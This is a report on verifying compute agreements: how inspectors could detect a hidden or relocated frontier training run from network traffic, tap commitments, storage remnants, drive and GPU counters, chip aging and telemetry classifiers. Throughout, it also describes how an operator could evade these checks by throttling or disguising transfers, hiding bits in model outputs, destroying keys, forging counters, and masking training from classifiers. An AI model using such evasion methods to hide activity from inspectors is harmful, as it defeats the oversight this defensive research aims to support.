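Suppose the operator splits the second half of the example run among ten sites of 5,000 chips each, which combine their changes every 500 iterations. Unless it compresses the data, each site has to send at least 2 TB per exchange, which averages 32 gigabits a second. A site of that size serving customers at full capacity would send about 15 gigabits a second, by Cankaya's estimate. Over the 29 days needed to finish the run, each site would send about 10 PB in these exchanges, or 700 times the size of the checkpoint.

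Splitting the run this way makes each site look smaller but creates much more traffic between sites than a single move. Inside each site, the chips would probably still exchange gradients in every iteration, so the internal counters would look like those of a smaller training run. Better methods could reduce both kinds of traffic, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that future training might stay below their limits.

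### The traffic of a relocation

At 100 gigabits a second, the 14 TB checkpoint of the example run takes about 19 minutes to send. If the operator moves the run halfway through, the second site also needs the unused half of the training data, unless it already has a copy. Sending that 35 TB takes about another 47 minutes.

A traffic history with one reading every five minutes would show the checkpoint transfer as about four high readings. These would be obvious at a site that had been training and had few customers. Even at a site sending customers 150 gigabits a second, the transfer would raise outgoing traffic by two thirds.

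The operator could hide the transfer by slowing it down. Spreading it over a week would require only 185 megabits a second, about 0.1% of the traffic from such a busy site, but would delay the restart by a week. The operator could instead send an older checkpoint while training continues, but would lose the progress made since that checkpoint.

The size of the transfer is also a clue. A finished model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB, so an operator would struggle to explain a 14 TB transfer as the delivery of that model to an inference site. But a backup or dataset could easily be that large, and the operator can split the checkpoint or pad it.

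Up to three other parties may have a matching record:

- **The carrier** counts the traffic on its own equipment. Many carriers bill by five-minute averages and ignore the highest 5%, or 36 hours a month. A 19-minute transfer wouldn't change the bill, but it would appear in the underlying readings. If the operator rents bare fiber and connects its own equipment, the fiber's owner normally has no record of the traffic.
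- **A cloud provider** has upload times, volumes and charges if the checkpoint passes through rented storage.
- **The receiving site** has its own port counters, flow records and firewall logs.

Matching records from both ends are much stronger evidence than either record alone. If 14 TB left one site between 02:00 and 02:19 and 14 TB arrived at another in the same 19 minutes, the match would probably not be a coincidence. Carriers also have equipment for lawful wiretaps, and Cankaya mentions one such device installed at roughly 100 US providers. But these taps generally collect a target's traffic only after a legal order, so they would rarely have traffic from before an investigation.

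Encryption hides the names and contents of the files, but the carrier can still see the addresses at both ends, the times and the number of bytes, which encryption barely changes. If the operator runs an encrypted tunnel between its sites, the carrier sees only the addresses of the two gateways, not the servers behind them. Sending the data through a third location hides the final destination from the first carrier, but an inspector with records from each leg could still compare volumes and times.

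If someone carries the checkpoint out on drives, the outside network has no record of the transfer. The data still crosses the storage network to reach the drives, so it shows up in the internal counters. Writing 14 TB to a single hard drive at 250 MB a second would take almost 16 hours, while several fast solid-state drives working in parallel could finish in minutes. The inspector would then have to rely more on door logs, camera footage and any copies left on drives. At the second site, 14 TB of new files without matching incoming traffic would suggest a delivery by hand, although companies also ship large datasets this way for ordinary reasons.

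### Fixing the evidence in advance

The operator controls most of these records and can delete or alter them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* and Cankaya's system overview propose using cryptographic commitments to get around this. A cryptographic commitment is a short code, fixed in advance, that later shows whether a stored record has changed. Here, the code is a hash, calculated from the data with a standard formula. Changing a single bit of the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the data from the hash alone.

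The two designs differ in some details, but the protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The operator and the inspector agree on a group of chips and make sure that all its outside traffic passes through taps, devices that copy network traffic. Guards, cameras and sensors watch for other connections.
2. The taps overwrite unused or freely chosen fields in the packet headers and send the packets on at fixed times, so that the operator can't hide messages in either. Where this requires random numbers, both sides contribute to them so that neither can choose the result.
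3. The taps hash the contents of the packets in groups and send only the hashes to the inspector. A glass splitter gives the operator an identical copy of this signal, so it can check that no secrets are leaving. Both sides record when each hash arrives.
4. The operator stores the original traffic and keeps a list of what it was, such as the answer to a particular request.
5. At any later time, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must enter the matching originals into sealed computers inside its own facility.
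6. These computers check the originals against the hashes, re-run the declared work and compare the results. The inspector receives only the verdict.

If an original is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator fails the challenge. If the re-run produces a different output, the declaration may be false or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the two sides have to investigate.

After a run was moved over the network, the inspector would already have hashes of the checkpoint traffic. The operator could refuse to produce the 14 TB of data, but it couldn't delete the hashes. If each hash covered a fixed number of packets, the inspector could also use the number of hashes to estimate how much data had left.

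Taps on the outside network provide less direct evidence of a paused run, because the checkpoint may never leave the building, but they could still help with the compute balance. Under the assumptions in *Fingerprinting*, 50,000 chips serving customers at full speed would send out about 100 PB in 58.5 days. If the chips had been training instead, the operator would have far too little committed traffic to support a claim that they were serving customers. The operator could send meaningless data to fill the gap, but that data would fail the re-run.

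To observe training directly, the inspector would need taps on the internal network. Cankaya proposes sampling the traffic at random because there is too much to store in full. A 0.01% sample from a 256-GPU unit is about 20 gigabits a second, which one processor could handle. Over the example run, the sample would add up to about eight minutes of full traffic. The taps could store the sampled gradients themselves, and the inspector could later check them by repeating part of the declared training.

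Cankaya estimates that the outside taps would need $885,000 in materials for a data center with 200,000 GPUs, or about 0.01% of the data center's cost, even if traffic were 100 times higher than expected. Internal taps would cost more, at 0.3–0.5% for the storage network and 0.2–1.5% for the optical links between accelerators. The operator would also have to store the original traffic. *Fingerprinting* estimates that this would take 1,260 PB a year for 100,000 GPUs, or about €22.5 million in hard drives, and describes the figure as a pessimistic upper limit.

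The full system still needs to be built and tested. One unsolved problem is that an operator can hide data in a language model's answers. A re-run doesn't always reproduce an answer exactly, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences, which leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. With 50,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is 10 megabits a second. Sending the whole checkpoint this way would take about 130 days. Sending only the parameters would take 19 days, and the operator could probably resume training from them with some loss of progress. Software that makes inference exactly repeatable would remove most of this hidden capacity, and *Fingerprinting* reports that DeepSeek has released such software for one of its large models.

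Physical obstacles also limit the internal taps. A splitter weakens the light, and many short links have little signal to spare. Copper cables, which connect the chips in many newer racks, can't be split passively. Google builds groups of more than 9,000 accelerators, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could fit inside one without sending traffic through a tap between groups.

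Drives carried out by hand bypass the taps, so the system also depends on searches at the door. The taps also can't recover traffic from before they were installed. At a site without taps, an inspector could hash the existing network records on the first day. This would reveal any later changes to them, but not changes the operator had already made.

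## What remains on storage drives and in memory after files are deleted?

When the operator sends a checkpoint to another site, the original stays on the first site's drives until someone deletes it. Deletion normally removes only the file's name and the record of where its data is, so the data can survive for a while, but an operator with modern drives can erase the data itself within seconds. The drives also keep running totals of how much they have written. These totals are much harder to remove, but an investigator can learn little from them about what the data was.

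### What a run stores and where

Most of a run's files are on shared storage, which is either a shared file system or an object store. A shared file system makes many drives appear to all the servers as one tree of folders. An object store keeps files under unique names and delivers them over the network. Each server also has a few local drives for temporary files. This table lists the usual locations.

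| Stored item | Usual location | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints, 14 TB each | shared storage, sometimes with recent copies on local drives | a partly trained model, with optimizer state that inference doesn't need |
| Training data, about 70 TB | shared storage, with pieces on local drives | text already converted to tokens and shuffled |
| Program logs | shared storage or a log server | step numbers, errors and restarts |
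| Compiled code | local drives of each server | which calculations the chips ran |
| Source code and settings | home directories, code repository, backups | the planned model size and number of steps |

Compiled code is easy to overlook. Training software translates its calculations into programs for a particular chip and array size, and often saves these programs so that it can restart faster. A saved program for the backward pass is good evidence of training, because serving a finished model doesn't need one. The array sizes could also help an inspector estimate how large the model was. Each of the example run's 6,250 servers might have its own copy, so a clean-up would have to reach all of them. However, a small experiment would leave similar files, and the value of these files as evidence is inferred from how the software works.

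Missing checkpoints are not suspicious in themselves. Saving one every 30 minutes for 58.5 days produces 2,808 checkpoints, or about 39 PB, so the operator would normally delete old ones during the run.

### How a solid-state drive deletes data

A solid-state drive stores data in flash memory, which it writes in small pages, typically 16 kB, but erases only in blocks of many megabytes. It can't change a page without first erasing the whole block, so new data always goes to an empty page. The drive keeps a mapping table that links each address the server uses to a physical location. It also spreads writes across the blocks so that none wears out early, a technique called wear levelling.

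The drive also has more flash than the server can access. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of flash and 900 GB of usable capacity. Because the drive rotates its blocks, user data can end up anywhere in the 1,024 GB.

Deletion happens in stages:

1. The file system removes the file's name and marks its addresses as free. The data is still there, and an administrator can read it by address until something overwrites it.
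2. The server sends a trim command, which tells the drive that it no longer needs those addresses. Some systems send it immediately, some once a week and some never.
3. The drive removes the addresses from its mapping table. If the server reads them now, it normally gets zeros.
4. Later, during garbage collection, the drive moves any data still in use out of a block and erases the whole block. Only then is the deleted data physically gone.

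Between the third and fourth stages, the data still exists, but the server can't reach it. An inspector would have to use the manufacturer's service tools or remove the flash chips and read them directly. The Open Compute Project's *Datacenter NVMe SSD Specification* requires drives to report what share of their spare blocks they have already erased. If that share is low right after a clean-up, old data might remain.

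Trim makes the biggest difference to how long an inspector has to recover deleted data. In the example run, each drive receives an average of 336 GB of new data a day across 2,000 drives. At that rate, writing the full capacity of a 7.68 TB drive once would take about 23 days, so parts of the last checkpoint could remain readable for several weeks if the file system never sends trim commands. If it sends them immediately, ordinary reads stop returning the deleted data almost at once.

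### Erasing a whole drive

Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish three levels of erasure. Clearing protects against someone who reads the drive through its normal interface. Purging also protects against the best laboratory techniques but leaves the drive usable, and destruction makes it unusable. In this table, the time limits for block erase and cryptographic erase come from the Open Compute Project, and the other times are illustrative.

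| Method | How it works | Time for a 7.68 TB drive | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | the server fills every address with new data | about an hour at 2 GB a second | old data in spare blocks |
| Block erase | the drive erases its flash blocks | at most 77 seconds | nothing, if the drive does it correctly |
| Cryptographic erase | the drive replaces the key that encrypts its contents | at most 10 seconds | encrypted data without a key |
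| Physical destruction | a machine shreds, melts or burns the drive | minutes, plus transport | nothing on the drive |

Overwriting was the usual way to erase magnetic hard drives, and some organizations repeated it as many as 39 times. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against repeated passes because they add very little protection. On flash storage, overwriting can miss spare blocks even after many passes. The drive's own erase commands reach those blocks, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented the commands properly.

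That trust has sometimes been misplaced. Wei and colleagues (2011), in *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, erased drives in various ways and then read the flash chips directly. Built-in erase commands worked when manufacturers had implemented them correctly, but some had not. Overwriting all the visible space twice usually removed the data, but none of the methods for overwriting a single file worked reliably. Those drives are very old, and current data-center models may well do better, so an inspector can't count on finding faulty ones.

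Cryptographic erase is fast because the drive discards only a key. An operator can do the same for storage spread over many machines by encrypting the files in software and later destroying the key. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that this may be the only workable way to purge data from cloud storage, where the customer can't reach the physical drives. NIST (2025) expanded its guidance on the method in the final version, including when an organization may rely on keys it manages outside the drive.

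An operator that uses outside keys could leave a paused run's encrypted 14 TB checkpoint on the drives, remove the key from the site and tell the inspector that it had erased the data. A key is typically 32 bytes long, so an employee could carry it out on a slip of paper and the operator could resume the run months later. The inspector couldn't distinguish this checkpoint from data whose key was really gone. One remedy is to require the operator to overwrite or block-erase any data that it says it can't read, which is a small burden for an honest operator.

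### Fragments of a checkpoint

Shared storage makes recovery harder still because it splits each file into stripes and spreads them over many drives. If 1 MB stripes are spread over 2,000 drives, each drive holds about 7,000 stripes of each checkpoint, or 7 GB. Nobody could rebuild the model from one drive, and even with all the drives, it would be difficult to put the stripes in order without the file system's records.

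An inspector doesn't need to rebuild the model to find evidence of training, however. One of the optimizer's running averages is of squared gradients, so its values are never negative and most are tiny. A 1 MB piece holds 250,000 of these values at four bytes each, and a series that long would look very different from text, video or the weights of a finished model. Even a few unencrypted pieces could be good evidence of training, although a small, permitted training job would leave similar pieces. If the operator encrypted the storage, as large companies commonly do, the pieces look like random numbers and this test doesn't work.

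### File names, snapshots and replicas

The file system keeps file names, sizes, owners and timestamps separately from the contents, often on different servers. Many file systems also write each change to a journal before making it, so they can recover from a crash. The journal may therefore list recently deleted files, but it is small, and a busy server often overwrites old entries within hours. Some storage systems can also keep a longer log of changes if the operator turns it on.

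A list of names can be informative even without the contents. If a log showed a new 14 TB folder every 30 minutes, with step numbers in the names rising from zero to 2.5 million, it would show a training run's progress almost as clearly as an experiment tracker. The operator's administrators can change names and times, but they would also have to change every copy of the list.

There may be several copies, because storage systems exist partly to protect against accidental deletion:

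- **Snapshots** preserve the file system as it was at one moment. A deleted file continues to occupy space until the last snapshot containing it expires, which may take days or months.
- **Replicas** are second copies on other drives or at another site. Some follow deletions immediately, while others lag behind.
- **Object-store versions** preserve earlier copies of a file. In a store with this feature, an ordinary delete command may only hide the file.
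- **Backups** often leave out checkpoints because of their size but include source code, settings and logs. The backup system also has a catalog of the files it has copied.

An administrator can usually delete all of these copies except those in locked storage, which some companies use to protect against ransomware. The lock prevents even administrators from deleting a file before a set date. An inspector should ask which systems have such locks and look there first for code and logs. The usefulness of the other copies depends on the site's settings, which the inspector can compare with the site's written backup policy.

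### The counts that drives keep

Servers communicate with most data-center solid-state drives through a standard called NVMe, which defines a health log used to warn owners when a drive is wearing out. According to NVM Express (2024), the industry group that maintains the standard, the log covers the life of the drive's controller and survives power cycles unless the standard specifies otherwise. The drive keeps the log's totals in permanent memory, so they also survive resets.

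On drives that meet the Open Compute Project's stricter requirements, the health log also survives formatting and every kind of purge. SANBlaze, a supplier of tests for storage equipment, has one that checks whether the log survives formatting. The following table combines the NVMe standard with the Open Compute Project's requirements.

| Reading | What it shows | What happens when the operator erases the drive |
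|---|---|---|
| Data written | total that servers have written, in units of 512,000 bytes | stays |
| Power-on hours | time powered, possibly without some low-power periods | stays |
| Unsafe shutdowns | how often the drive lost power without warning | stays |
| Percentage used | estimated wear | stays, and can never fall |
| Erase counts | highest and lowest number of erasures of any usable flash block | stay, and the server can't reset them |
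| Sanitize status | result and type of the latest full erase | changes to describe the new erase |
| Persistent event log | dated list of restarts, formats, erasures, firmware changes and other events | stays under the stricter requirements, but the basic standard lets an erase alter it |

A drive's sanitize status shows whether the drive has ever been sanitized, whether the erase succeeded, and whether anyone has written data since. If 2,000 drives all show a successful erase and no data written since, the operator has clearly emptied them. That isn't proof of a hidden run, because honest operators also erase drives before reassigning or selling them.

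The status contains no date, so the inspector needs the event log to find out when the erase happened. That log is optional under NVM Express, but the Open Compute Project requires it, with room for at least 5 MiB of events. The Open Compute Project also requires drives to record security actions such as the creation of a new encryption key, so a cryptographic erase inside the drive would leave an entry. The drive would not record the operator destroying a software key stored elsewhere.

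The event log can also include dated copies of the health log. Each takes up about half a kilobyte, so a 5 MiB event log can hold nearly 10,000 of them if it contains nothing else. At one copy a day, that is more than enough to record the drive's daily writing over its likely working life. Not every drive saves daily copies, and the operator could use the server to set the drive's clock wrong. But the log also records clock changes, and the inspector can compare the dates with the power-on hours.

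When the event log is full, the drive discards the oldest entries first. An operator might try to push out old entries by restarting the drive thousands of times, but this would leave thousands of restart entries and raise the power-cycle count. Altered firmware or a manufacturer's service tools might get around all of these protections, because the specifications limit only what a server can do with ordinary commands.

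Some newer drives may also report their lifetime power consumption, a feature supported by the version of NVMe that NVM Express (2025) announced. The same version allows a cryptographic erase of one section of a drive, so an operator could remove one project's data without touching the rest.

### Does the example run stand out in the write totals?

If the operator spreads the example run's 39.3 PB of checkpoints evenly over 2,000 drives, each drive writes 19.7 TB, at an average of 4 MB a second. A storage system that keeps three copies of everything would triple both figures, bringing the data written to each drive to 59 TB.

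Neither amount is unusual. Manufacturers commonly rate data-center drives for one full write of their capacity per day over five years, which is about 14 PB for a 7.68 TB drive. Writing 20 TB would use up 0.14% of that drive's rated life, and its percentage-used reading might not change. A sample health log in the test files of Chromium, Google's open-source project, shows 48 TB written in 824 powered hours. That is more than twice the 20 TB, in less time than the example run lasts, though the log is a single example and may not come from a data center.

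The total also doesn't distinguish training from inference. With 50,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, an inference service that saved only the text of its answers would write about 2 PB in 58.5 days. If it saved all its outgoing traffic, it would write about 100 PB, well over twice as much as the training run. The operator could also reduce the training run's total to 3.3 PB, or 1.6 TB per drive, by saving a checkpoint only every six hours, though it would then lose more work with each failure.

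The totals are more useful for checking a specific claim. If the operator says that a group of drives has been almost empty since installation, a total of 20 TB on each drive contradicts that. Checkpoints of a fixed size saved at fixed intervals produce an unusually steady write rate, though failures and restarts would make it less even. A dated history showing about 336 GB a day on all 2,000 drives, ending on the day the hall's power use fell, would therefore be much harder to explain than the total alone.

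The counters can also show that someone tried to erase a drive by overwriting it. Overwriting a 7.68 TB drive once adds 7.68 TB to its write total, almost 40% of what the whole run wrote to it. Drives that meet the Open Compute Project's requirements don't write any data during a block erase or cryptographic erase, so those methods don't leave this trace. Replacing the drives would remove their counters from the site but introduce new serial numbers.

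### What is left in working memory

A server's main memory and the fast memory on its accelerators are volatile, meaning they need power to hold their contents. Both store each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware has to refresh it many times a second. During the example run, they contain everything an inspector would want to see, including the model, the optimizer state, the running program and the encryption keys.

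Halderman and colleagues (2008) found in *Lest We Remember* that the main memory of most computers then in use kept its contents for several seconds after the power went off at room temperature, and much longer when cooled. They used this to recover encryption keys from machines that had just lost power. To do the same, an inspector would have to be at the server when it lost power or very soon after. Many newer processors also scramble what they write to memory, which makes the method harder.

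A restart erases most of what remains in memory, because server firmware normally writes to all of the main memory at startup to prepare its error correction. Even without a restart, the next job overwrites much of the memory the old one used. If the operator switches the hall to inference after a pause, the accelerators soon hold a different model, so an inspector who arrives a month later should expect to find nothing from the old run in memory.

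Memory is worth examining mainly if the operator has suspended the job without ending it, leaving the model loaded on idle chips. Data in memory can also end up on a drive, where it lasts longer. The operating system may move part of main memory to disk when it runs short, and a program that crashes may save a copy of its memory for engineers to study. Long runs have many hardware failures, so some of these crash files could remain on local drives. However, large sites often turn off both features because they slow the servers or fill the drives.

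### Proving that memory is empty

Some verification schemes would have operators periodically wipe all the memory in a group of machines, so that they couldn't carry a hidden training run from one period to the next. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design on how to convince an inspector who trusts neither the operator nor its hardware that a machine has erased all its memory.

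The method fills the memory with numbers that the machine can't produce quickly on demand:

1. The inspector sends the machine a short random seed.
2. The machine calculates a long series of codes from it. Each code is a hash of its own position and of several earlier codes, so the machine can't skip ahead.
3. The machine fills all of its memory and storage with these codes, which overwrites whatever was there.
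4. The inspector asks for the codes at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer.

If the machine had kept 14 GB of hidden data, it would lack the codes that belong there and would have to recalculate them when asked. The processor in the experiments could compute about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond. The team arranged the series so that recalculating any stored code would take at least 65,536 hashes, too many to finish in time. The machine also has to fill all the space at once, or it could move the hidden data from one drive to another before the wipe.

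This security takes a lot of computation, since the machine discards most of the hashes as intermediate results. By one calculation, filling 130 GiB of memory as a single series would take about 61 hours and 9.1 trillion hashes, over 2,000 times as many as fit in it. Dividing the memory into smaller pieces, each with its own series, made the process much faster. samdorey estimates from measurements on a server with Nvidia H200s that one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, excluding its drives.

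Including the drives raises the estimate to over 24 hours. That figure is based on a test of a single 1 TB drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 MB a second. The drive slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, filling 15 TB takes about a day. Data-center drives usually sustain higher speeds, and a system could fill several at once, so the real time may be much shorter.

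The wiping program needs some memory to run, so it can never wipe all of it. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the team wiped more than 1,900 MB of 2 GB. On a GPU server with a minimal operating system, they expect to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped. The server also can't address the spare flash inside its drives. If 15 TB of drives had the same proportion of spare flash as NIST's example, the server would be unable to address about 2 TB. That is enough space for the finished trillion-parameter model, though the operator would need altered firmware to hide it there.

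These times don't apply to an operator deleting its own files, which only has to be confident that they are gone and doesn't have to prove it to anyone. Drives that meet the Open Compute Project's requirements complete a cryptographic erase within 10 seconds and a block erase of 15 TB within two and a half minutes. The operator can send the command to every drive in the hall at the same time, so a few hours' notice of an inspection is more than enough.

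A provable wipe also destroys evidence. If inspectors want one at the start of an agreement, they should first copy the file lists, snapshots, event logs and health readings, and examine the memory of any machine still running.

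## Do accelerators keep a record of how they were used?

The GPUs in wide use keep no lifetime total of the operations they have performed, unlike solid-state drives, which keep a lifetime total of the data written to them. They do count energy, errors and repairs, and some of those counts survive a reset, so an inspector may be able to tell heavily used chips from new ones. To learn what the chips were doing, the inspector would need readings that somebody saved during the run, or chips designed to save evidence themselves.

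### What a GPU counts

Administrators read a GPU's counters through its driver, the program a server uses to control the GPU. A volatile counter loses its value when the GPU resets or loses power, or when the driver reloads. A persistent counter is stored in permanent memory on the board and keeps its value through all three events.

GPU utilization is a live percentage with no history. Nvidia's definitions, copied in Chromium, describe it as the share of the last sample period during which at least one program was running on the GPU. The period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second. A program that uses only a small part of the chip can therefore show 100%, just as a training job does.

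The energy counter is more informative. It gives the GPU's total energy consumption since the driver last reloaded, according to Nvidia's manual page for the command that reads it, *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption*. If an H100 averaged 600 W, the example run would add about 840 kWh to its counter. A chip idling at 70 W would add about 100 kWh in the same time.

However, the total doesn't show when the energy was used. Suppose the driver loaded 100 days ago, the chip trained for 58.5 days, and it has been idle since. The counter would show about 912 kWh, the same as if the chip had drawn a steady 380 W for all 100 days.

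Many of these totals could survive the run. At the Llama 3 failure rate, the example run's roughly 1,400 interruptions, spread at random, would leave about 80% of its servers unaffected, and restarting the job on those servers doesn't require reloading the driver. The pause is a greater risk to the evidence. *help query gpu*, a copy of the help text for Nvidia's monitoring tool, describes a "persistence mode" that keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU. If that mode is off, ending the training job might clear the counter, and even if it is on, an administrator can clear the counter by restarting the server.

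GPUs also count memory errors. They store extra bits alongside their data to detect, and usually correct, flipped bits. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) lists separate counts for the main memory, two levels of cache and the registers, though the set differs between GPU families. Nvidia's tool distinguishes volatile error counts from aggregate ones, which accumulate over the GPU's life. According to Nvidia, an administrator can reset the volatile counts at any time, but the tool doesn't support clearing the aggregate counts on Ampere GPUs (which include the A100) or newer ones.

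Even an aggregate count can be wrong. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes H100s that reported 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 errors, the largest number a 64-bit counter can hold. The cause was a miscalculation, and Dell's remedy is a newer driver. The case also shows a weakness in the evidence, because the inspector sees a number that has passed through software the operator installed.

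Repairs to a GPU's memory are permanent. Each memory bank has spare rows, and the GPU substitutes one when a row starts to fail. Nvidia's *Row Remapping* gives a maximum of 512 such repairs, each of which takes effect after a reset. GPUs older than Ampere instead stop using the faulty part of the memory, and the driver stores its address in permanent memory on the board, as Nvidia's *Dynamic Page Retirement* explains.

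In the table, the entry for link errors describes common practice, and the others follow Nvidia's documentation.

| Reading | What it shows | How long it lasts | Can an administrator clear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | share of the last moment in which any program ran | no history | nothing to clear |
| Energy | total consumption | until the driver reloads | yes, by reloading the driver |
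| Volatile memory errors | errors since the driver loaded | until the driver reloads | yes |
| Aggregate memory errors | errors over the GPU's life | persistent | not with Nvidia's tool, on Ampere and newer |
| Remapped rows | permanent memory repairs | life of the GPU | no |
| Link errors | faulty transfers between GPUs | usually until a reset | usually yes |
| Per-process statistics | resources that each program used, including after it ends | only if someone turned them on | yes |
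| Event log | faults and other events | until the driver reloads | yes, by reloading the driver |

Other makers' chips may differ in what an administrator can erase. Some AMD boards also store a list of bad memory pages in non-volatile memory, but AMD's Linux driver includes a command to empty it, intended for use after tests with artificial errors. An inspector should therefore check whether a product's records can be erased before treating a low error count as evidence of light use.

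None of these readings can be used to count the operations an accelerator has performed. Energy per operation varies too much for the energy counter to provide a count, and memory errors depend on heat, manufacturing flaws and chance as well as use. The per-process statistics come closest to a job history, but they show only how programs used the hardware, not their purpose.

### What errors on 50,000 chips could suggest

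One chip's error count is weak evidence of how heavily the chip was used, but the total for a hall is less sensitive to chance. Suppose, using rates invented for illustration, that busy chips need one remapped row per ten chip-years and idle chips need half as many. The example run amounts to about 8,000 chip-years, so it would produce about 800 repairs, compared with 400 in an idle hall. Chance would move the 800 by only about 28 either way.

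The main difficulty is knowing what error rate to expect, since rates may vary between batches of chips and may be higher in hot halls. The counts also include errors from before the run, so the inspector needs an earlier reading for comparison. The site's monitoring system might have stored one, and repair tickets could supply some dates.

If no earlier reading exists, the inspector could compare two halls at the same site. A hall the operator describes as unused should have fewer errors than one that has been serving customers, provided the chips are the same model, age and batch. A similar or higher count would justify further questions, but it wouldn't be evidence of training in particular, because inference also keeps memory busy and hot. This method is based on reasoning about how the counters work, and an inspector would need real error rates from large fleets before relying on it.

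### Physical aging

An accelerator's transistors wear with use. While a transistor is on, electric charge slowly becomes trapped in and around its insulating layer, which raises the voltage it needs to switch. Fast-moving electrons cause similar damage each time it switches. Both effects make the transistor slower, and heat speeds up the first. Part of the damage reverses when the power is off, so a chip that has rested for a month may show slightly less wear than it did on the day the run stopped.

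Researchers study this effect because dealers sometimes sell used chips as new. One test uses a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that switches on and off at a frequency set by the gates' speed. A designer can put two on the chip, one that runs whenever the chip does and one that stays off except during tests. They age differently, so the gap between their frequencies indicates how much the chip has been used. For chips without these sensors, researchers measure how long signals take to travel along selected paths, or examine the pattern in which memory cells start up, and compare the results with those from new chips.

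Much of this research involves simpler chips such as microcontrollers and programmable logic. Its detection rates may not carry over to data-center GPUs, which continually adjust their own voltage and clock speed, so the approach is best regarded as unproven for AI accelerators.

Chips also age fastest when new, so a run on older chips is harder to detect. Suppose that slowing grows with the fifth root of time in use and reaches 5% after five years, a plausible curve but not a measurement of any GPU. The example run would slow a new chip by 2.5%. For a chip already used for a year, it would increase the total slowing only from 3.62% to 3.73%. New chips of the same model can differ in speed by much more than this 0.11-percentage-point change.

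The inspector would need speed measurements from before the run. Manufacturers test chips at the factory and may have kept suitable data. Averaging over a whole hall would reduce the effect of random differences between chips. If individual chips varied by 2%, the average of 50,000 would be uncertain by only about 0.01%. But averaging wouldn't remove the effect of a small temperature difference between the earlier and later measurements, because it would affect every chip in the same direction.

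Even a perfect measurement of a chip's aging would give only its total use, weighted by heat and voltage. Training and inference use the same transistors for most of their arithmetic, so a chip that trained for two months would probably age almost identically to one that ran inference for two months at the same temperature.

### Recognizing training in the chips' own readings

Readings saved every second can show much more than a final total. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine measurements each second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the server's processor. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the GPU, and it doesn't reveal the model or its training data.

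The study used 1,404 recordings from nine models of Nvidia GPU, about 117 GPU-hours in total. The workloads included ordinary training and inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The software cuts each recording into 30-second windows and calculates 166 features for each, such as average power and how regularly the power pattern repeats. A random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, then classifies each window as containing training or not.

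The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on recordings it hadn't seen. It missed about 1% of training and labeled about 3% of other work as training. In a hall of 50,000 chips serving customers, it would wrongly flag about 1,500 chips at any moment, so an inspector would have to look at patterns across chips and over longer periods.

The time patterns matter because averages alone can mislead. Rahman and Tajdari found that 35% of 286 inference setups had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. This limits what an inspector could do with old records, because one reading a minute, as on the Harvard cluster, would hide patterns lasting a few seconds. Rahman and Tajdari leave tests of other sampling rates to future work. Keeping all nine readings from every chip each second would take 4.6 TB for the whole example run, at two bytes per reading.

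They also spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognize them. The fairest test of a disguise leaves it out of the classifier's training, since a real operator might use one that nobody has seen. The table shows some of the results.

| Disguise that the classifier had not seen | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Four ways of disguising training across several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
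| Training mixed with up to 20 times as much inference | 87% |
| A controller that steers the GPU's utilization | 80% |
| Training at low utilization | 59% |
| Training the full model, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 87% |
| Training a small add-on, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 42.6% |

In the hardest case, the evader was able to study an earlier version of the classifier, changed only a small set of extra parameters, and mixed inference into the training. An operator training a trillion-parameter model from scratch couldn't use this method. The tests on several GPUs are more relevant to the example run, but they used at most eight GPUs in one server, while the example run would use 6,250 servers. After training on a disguise, the classifier detected every case of it.

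Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy measurements will always give the detector an advantage. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on them. But an inspector usually doesn't know how many tokens the chips processed, and inference on three times as many tokens could use the same energy. The classifier therefore still depends on the pattern of energy use as well as the total.

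### When the operator controls the counters

A site's operator controls the driver, the monitoring program and the stored readings, so it could record a real month of inference and present it as the month in question. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that anyone with administrator rights on the server can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that the H100 has no built-in sealed log.

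Rahman and Tajdari accept this objection. Their accuracy figures assume that nobody has altered the readings, and they list three protections that would justify the assumption:

1. The monitoring program reads the counters through a path that the operator can't change, for example inside protected firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip).
2. The hardware signs each reading with a secret key. It also includes a fresh random number from the inspector, so that the operator can't replay old readings.
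3. The server verifies the monitoring program at startup, so that the operator can't replace it with one that labels everything as inference.

Attestation is a form of proof in which hardware signs a statement about its own state. It could make a stored history much more credible, but only if the hardware signed the readings when they were recorded.

Another response is to compare the GPU's readings with those of an outside meter. Rahman and Tajdari also measured power at the wall socket for 49 workloads on one desktop computer. During ordinary work, wall power rose by 0.97 W for each watt that the GPU reported. Several of the disguises kept the main processor busy, which raised the computer's power use outside the GPU from the usual 68–80 W to 180–230 W. The wall meter showed this increase, which the GPU's counters did not record.

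An inspector can run a crude version of the same check on old records by comparing the chips' stored power readings with the utility's. A careful forger would make the totals agree and invent a pattern that looks like inference. The inspector would need an outside recording as detailed as the forged one to expose this, such as one from a current probe on the GPU's power cables.

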